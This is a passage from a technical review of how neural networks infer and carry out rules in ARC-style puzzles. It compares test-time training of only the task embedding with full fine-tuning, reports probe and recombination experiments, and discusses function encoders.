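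This takes about 70 seconds per puzzle on one graphics processor. The model then answers the test input at 510 combinations of size and position, and submits the two most common answers. It solved 54.5% of the evaluation puzzles.

Hu and colleagues also varied the number of offline puzzles. Accuracy rose from 26.4% with no offline puzzles to 43.1% with 16, 49.6% with 80 and 54.5% with 400. More varied training helped, but even a network that had never trained on any other puzzle learned about a quarter of the test puzzles from their own demonstrations. Without that earlier training, its embedding could not have selected a rule the network had already learned.

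### Fitting only the embedding

Deliège and colleagues compared this standard procedure, which they call Full-TTT (TTT stands for test-time training), with two others. Embed-TTT freezes the network and fits only the embedding, which is less than 0.01% of the model's parameters. Embed-Full-TTT starts the same way, then freezes the embedding and trains the network. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved within two attempts, after offline training on ARC-AGI-1's training puzzles. ConceptARC and Mini-ARC are smaller collections in the same format.

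| Test puzzles | Embedding only | Whole model | Embedding, then network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 evaluation | 17.2 | 53.8 | 55.2 |
| ConceptARC | 14.4 | 32.5 | 37.5 |
| Mini-ARC | 34.9 | 62.4 | 71.1 |

The frozen network could solve about 69 of the 400 evaluation puzzles when given a suitable vector. It may have learned some of their rules from similar training puzzles. Most of the other puzzles that the model eventually solved required changes to the network.

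A more thorough search helped only slightly. Fitting up to eight embeddings per puzzle and keeping the one with the lowest error on the demonstrations raised the score from 17.2% to 18.5%. Applying two embeddings one after the other raised it to 20.3%. Poor search therefore probably caused few of the remaining failures, and execution failure is the more likely cause of most. Some embeddings might also fit the demonstrations but give the wrong answer to the test input.

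Fitting the embedding first solved only about six more puzzles on ARC-AGI-1 than tuning everything at once. This gain could be noise, because Hu and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points between runs of the standard procedure. The gains on the other two collections were larger.

### Finding the original embedding again

Deliège and colleagues tested whether fitted vectors are meaningful by treating the 400 training puzzles as new and fitting an embedding for each. They then checked whether the puzzle's original embedding was among the five stored embeddings nearest to the fitted one. It was for 86.25% of the puzzles with Embed-TTT but only 6.5% with Full-TTT, compared with 1.3% by chance.

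Embed-TTT also preserved more of the relations between puzzles. On average, a puzzle's ten nearest neighbours after fitting included 33% of its original ten, compared with 4% for Full-TTT. Random neighbours would give about 2.5%.

Recovering an old embedding shows that the search can return to a region the frozen network can use. It does not show that the embedding describes a rule, because a network that had memorised each puzzle could pass the same test. Failure to recover the embedding is also hard to interpret, since several vectors may produce the same answers. The original embedding was easier to recover for puzzles the model solved (91.2%) than for those it failed (77.1%), perhaps because the stored embedding of a failed puzzle was not good.

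Unfamiliar puzzles have no original to recover, so Deliège and colleagues looked at which known puzzles were closest to them. Under Embed-TTT, the closest pairs shared rules, and one pair was the duplicate mentioned earlier. They then matched each ARC puzzle to the nearest puzzle in ConceptARC, where every puzzle illustrates one of 16 concepts. The matched puzzle's concept agreed with a human annotation for 29 of 80 evaluation puzzles, or 36%. They give chance as about 6%, but annotators could list up to three concepts per puzzle, so chance may have been as high as 19%, which is still below the observed rate. However, distance to the nearest training puzzle usually predicted poorly whether the model would solve a new one.

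### Reading the rule with a linear probe

A linear probe is a simple model trained to predict a known property from a network's internal vectors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that a successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) notes that probes can extract a surprising amount even from random features, so their accuracy should be compared with a baseline.

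Deliège and colleagues built two sets of puzzles and trained a separate Vision ARC on each. The first set has 15 rules, made by applying up to two of four simple operations to a single coloured cell. They trained the model on one puzzle per rule, then fitted embeddings for ten new puzzles per rule. A probe identified the rule from the Embed-TTT embedding every time, but from the Full-TTT embedding only 11.3% of the time (chance was 6.7%).

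For the second set, the 121 grid moves described earlier, the probe had to predict the horizontal and vertical displacement. Its root-mean-square error was 2.12 cells for Embed-TTT and 2.94 for Full-TTT. Neither is impressive, because always predicting "no move" would give 3.16 if the error is averaged over the two directions.

The researchers had trained these probes on the stored embeddings. When they instead refitted the training puzzles with each procedure and trained new probes on the resulting embeddings, the errors fell to 0.44 and 1.27. Accuracy on the 15 rules stayed at 100% for Embed-TTT and rose to 39.2% for Full-TTT. Full tuning therefore leaves some information about the rule in the embedding, but not in the form the original probes were trained to decode.

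The probes' high scores also don't establish that the network represents similar moves similarly, because every rule in the test had appeared in training, although the particular puzzles were new. Suppose the network had given each of the 121 moves a random vector of 512 numbers. With more dimensions than moves, a linear probe could fit all 121 pairs of displacements exactly. It would then succeed on any test embedding near the right random vector, even though the vectors for similar moves had nothing in common. High scores on moves withheld from the probe's training would rule this out.

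Other evidence suggests that the embeddings reflect how moves are related. A two-dimensional map of the embeddings, made without using the displacements, forms an almost regular grid. Each diagonal move, such as "three right and two up", combines a horizontal move with a vertical one. For 94% of the 100 diagonal moves, these two components each ranked first or second in similarity to the diagonal move among the purely horizontal and purely vertical moves. Diagonal moves were much less similar to "one right" and "one up", so the network seems to store "three right" as a separate item rather than as three times "one right".

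### Which unseen moves can the network perform?

Deliège and colleagues then left some moves out of training and fitted embeddings for them with the network frozen. The 121 moves can be arranged in an 11 by 11 table, with horizontal displacement along one side and vertical along the other. Success depended mainly on how many training moves shared the unseen move's row and how many shared its column. Performance rose sharply once both counts reached two.

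When training included three moves in every row and column, 33 in all, the network could perform nearly all of the other 88. It failed only on the puzzle in which nothing moves, probably because every training puzzle involved some movement. With 30 moves chosen at random, it did worse on moves whose row or column contained only one training move. The arrangement of the training tasks evidently mattered as well as their number.

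The same count accounts for two kinds of failure:

- In one arrangement, training included every purely horizontal move and every purely vertical one, but no diagonals. The model could not perform diagonal moves. The move "three right, two up" shares its column only with "three right" and its row only with "two up", so its count is 1.
- The model also failed on displacements beyond the trained range. If training never goes further than three places to the right, then "four right" has an empty column and a count of 0.

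The successes, which Deliège and colleagues call interpolation, are mostly recombination in the terms used here, because the horizontal and vertical parts had each appeared in training, though not together. A displacement missing from the middle of the range would also have a count of 0, so by this rule the network could not produce it. The half-cheetah, by contrast, ran well at speeds between its trained ones. Nearby speeds call for similar movements, whereas the output for moving a cell two places shares no coloured cell with the outputs for moving it one place or three.

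Two examples may be needed because a network that only ever sees "three right" without vertical movement can learn it as an indivisible action. Once "three right" also occurs with "two up" and "four down", reusing one code for it is simpler than learning each combination separately. Deliège and colleagues offer a similar explanation but did not test it separately.

The same lack of pressure may explain the earlier failure to find a vector that combines shifts of one and three places into a shift of four. Deliège and colleagues also tried running the network twice in a row, with two embeddings fitted jointly, but this failed too. That is surprising, because moving a cell one place and then three would move it four if the first pass produced a clean grid. Both vectors may be hard to fit through a blurred intermediate grid. By contrast, the Neural Language Interpreter could build long shifts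 from short ones because its decoder was designed to apply instructions in sequence.

### Adding a change of colour

In another experiment, each puzzle moved a blue cell, changed its colour, or did both. Training covered 49 moves without a colour change and eight colour changes without a move. The test used the 384 combinations of a move and a colour change. Most of the training moves were diagonal, so the network had practised combining horizontal and vertical movement, but it had never combined movement with a colour change.

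| Result on the combined puzzles | Embed-TTT | Full-TTT |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 0% | about 99.95% |
| Both parts among the 2 nearest training embeddings | 82.8% | 0% |
| Both parts among the 5 nearest | 98.2% | 0% |
| Both parts among the 10 nearest | 100% | 0% |

Embed-TTT therefore recovered the components of almost every combination but could not perform any of the combinations. This is consistent with the failure on diagonal moves. Each colour change had occurred with only one displacement (none), and each move with only one colour setting, so the count is again 1. Here the researchers also examined the embeddings, which let them see that the search had found something sensible.

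They conclude that the network induced the rule but failed to execute it. The failure to execute is well supported, since a search that works for trained rules failed on all 384 combinations. It is less certain that the network induced the rule. A vector that only moves the cell gets part of the output right, as does one that only recolours it. A search that cannot fully satisfy either requirement might settle on a compromise near both vectors. The neighbours of that compromise would then reveal the two parts of the rule even if it did not encode their combination.

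Full-TTT trained all 18 million parameters on each easy puzzle separately, so the changed weights could hold the whole solution. The embeddings it produced were closest to the correct colour change only 13.3% of the time, where chance was 12.5%. Its near-perfect score shows that the model can learn a rule from its demonstrations, but is not evidence that it inferred the rule and placed it among the rules it knew. Accuracy with a frozen network is lower but is better evidence about the embedding, because each success proves that some vector makes the existing network perform the task.

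### What recombination requires of the training set

The threshold of two also appears in a theoretical result. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) studied networks that recognise two properties of an image, such as colour and shape. They prove that two training combinations per property value are enough for a linear classifier to recognise all the others, assuming that the internal vector for a combination is the sum of one vector per property and that these property vectors are as independent as possible.

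Moves can illustrate why. Let $a_i$ be the vector for $i$ places right and $b_j$ the vector for $j$ places up. The unseen combination of three right and two up follows from three others:

$$(a_3+b_1)-(a_1+b_1)+(a_1+b_2)=a_3+b_2.$$

If each value occurred in only one combination, this subtraction would be impossible, because there would be no way to tell how much of the sum came from each part.

But the theorem assumes an additive structure that training often fails to produce. When Uselis and colleagues trained image networks from scratch on properties with three values each and two combinations per value, accuracy was near 100% on familiar combinations but dropped steeply on new ones for many properties. With between 25% and 75% of combinations in training, a probe could read the properties perfectly, yet accuracy on unseen combinations was 60–80%. It passed 90% on most datasets only when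 training covered more than three quarters of the combinations. The agreement between the theorem and the grid moves may therefore be a coincidence.

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, tested recombination with tasks instead of image properties. Each task was a small neural network whose weights were the sum of a few modules from a fixed set. An ordinary feedforward network received an input and a description of the task, which could be a set of examples. With 16 modules and up to three per task, the network explained 97% of the variation in the tasks' outputs when given examples from combinations of modules not seen in training.

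Recombination worked only if every module appeared in the training tasks and the modules did not fall into separate groups that never mixed. Both of Deliège and colleagues' failed recombinations broke the second condition, because horizontal moves never occurred with vertical ones in training, and movement never occurred with a change of colour. Performance also fell when modules appeared only rarely.

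Redhardt and colleagues found that success on new combinations of modules correlated with how well a linear decoder could recover a task's modules from the network's hidden layers. In one version, they gave the network the exact list of modules as input, but networks that failed to generalise had lost this list by their deeper layers. A correct embedding with separate parts is therefore not enough for generalisation unless the network conditioned on it has learned to use it.

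Fehr and Torr (2026), in *On-the-fly Weight Generation*, report a case where the more readable representation generalised worse. They used one-dimensional puzzles with 14 rules. An encoder reads three demonstrations, and its output generates all the weights of a tiny network that solves the puzzle. In one version, the encoder's output is combined with an identifier for the rule. The table gives the percentage of outputs that were entirely correct.

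| Test | With identifier | Without identifier |
|---|---|---|
| The 14 trained rules | 93.0 | 57.4 |
| New combinations of those rules | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| A rule left out of training | 0.3 | 9.1 |

When the network received the identifier, a linear probe recovered the rule from the generated weights 100% of the time, compared with 60.9% without it. The perfect score is unsurprising because the identifier was part of the input. A rule left out of training has no trained identifier, so any identifier the network receives for it is likely to cause errors, much as the wrong identifiers ruined TRM's answers.

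Even without identifiers, the system mostly failed on both kinds of new rule. The 9.1% is an average over 14 experiments, each leaving out one rule. Some of the rules are similar, such as moving by different distances, so a few easy cases could account for most of that average.

### Function encoders

A function encoder avoids both the trained encoder and the iterative search by restricting how the conditioned network uses $z$. Ingebrand, Thorpe and Topcu (2025), in *Function Encoders*, represent every task as a weighted sum of learned basis functions,

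$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j\, g_j(x),$$

where the $g_j$ are neural networks shared by all tasks and the coefficients $c$ are the task embedding. Least squares gives the coefficients directly from a new task's examples. The formula is the one Sikchi and colleagues used to fit a vector to a reward function, with basis functions in place of features and outputs in place of rewards. During training, the method solves for each task's coefficients and then adjusts the basis functions by gradient descent to reduce the remaining error. The basis functions don't have to be orthogonal. *Function Spaces Without Kernels* (2025) notes that linear independence is enough. *MoS-VLA* (2025) applies the idea to a robot model that follows written instructions, and minimises absolute instead of squared errors.

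This design makes the two kinds of failure easy to tell apart. Least squares has no poor local optima, so with plenty of accurate examples it finds the best coefficients. Any remaining error is the distance between the new task and the closest function the basis can express, which is execution error.

Ingebrand and colleagues sort new tasks by their relation to the training tasks, treated as functions:

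- A task in the convex hull is a weighted average of training tasks, with no negative weights. After training on slopes between −2 and 2, a slope of 1.4 is in the hull.
- A task in the linear span is a weighted sum with any weights. A slope of 5 is in the span, since $5x$ is 2.5 times $2x$.
- A task beyond the span is not a weighted sum of training tasks at all. The function $x^2$ is an example.

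These categories differ from interpolation, recombination and extrapolation as defined earlier, which depend on a task's parameters. A slope of 5 is extrapolation, yet it is easy for a function encoder. The function $\sin(2x)$ is an interpolation between $\sin(x)$ and $\sin(3x)$, but it is outside their span. Each of the 121 grid moves is also outside the span of the others. For a given input, each move colours a cell that every other move leaves blank, so no weighted sum of the others can colour it. A linear method would therefore not solve the puzzles where Embed-TTT failed.

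Ingebrand and colleagues compared function encoders to transformers, an autoencoder (which averages encoded examples into a $z$), MAML and several other methods. The table summarises the least-squares function encoder's results.

| Problem | In the convex hull | In the linear span | Beyond the span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic functions | new coefficients from −3 to 3: lowest error | coefficients from −20 to 20: the only method with low error | cubic functions: the only method with low error |
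| Recognising a class of image | new images of 90 trained classes: slightly ahead of Siamese networks, a specialised method | not tested | ten new classes: similar to Siamese networks |
| Locating a camera from its image | new images of six trained scenes: best | not tested | one new scene: best |
| Predicting a four-legged robot's next state | limb lengths and motor strength within the trained range: similar to a transformer and MAML | weighted sums of trained dynamics: clearly best | values well above the trained range: best stable result, with others close |

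The first column is a mild test in two of the four problems, because new images from a trained class or scene are new inputs to a familiar task. The robot tasks in the linear-span column have synthetic dynamics that don't match any robot that was built, and a method that works by taking weighted sums has an advantage on them.

No training task contained a cubic term, so with three basis functions the method could fit a cubic function only with the closest quadratic. For $x^3$ on inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the closest quadratic is $0.6x$, which leaves 16% of the function's mean square unexplained. With 100 basis functions, the quadratics need only three dimensions and training leaves the other 97 unconstrained, so least squares can use them to fit a cubic. This is closer to flexible curve fitting than to recognising a new kind of rule, and it requires enough examples to determine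 the extra coefficients. The image, camera and robot problems had 200 examples per task, whereas an ARC puzzle has about three.

Performance on cubic functions also depends on the spare basis functions being varied. When the researchers replaced one network with 100 outputs by 100 small separate networks, results in the hull and span barely changed, but results on cubic functions were much worse. Most of the separate networks had learned little of use. Ingebrand and colleagues also prove that, with enough suitable neural basis functions, a weighted sum can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region as closely as desired. The theorem does not guarantee that training on a particular set of tasks would find those functions.

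In the robot problem, training used limb lengths and motor strengths between half and the full default values, and the hardest test used 1.5 to 2 times the default. Early in training, the autoencoder made better predictions for these larger robots than any other method, but its predictions for them got worse as it continued to train on the smaller ones. Adding basis functions to the function encoder made little difference to its error on the larger robots, although adding up to about 50 improved its predictions in the hull and the span.
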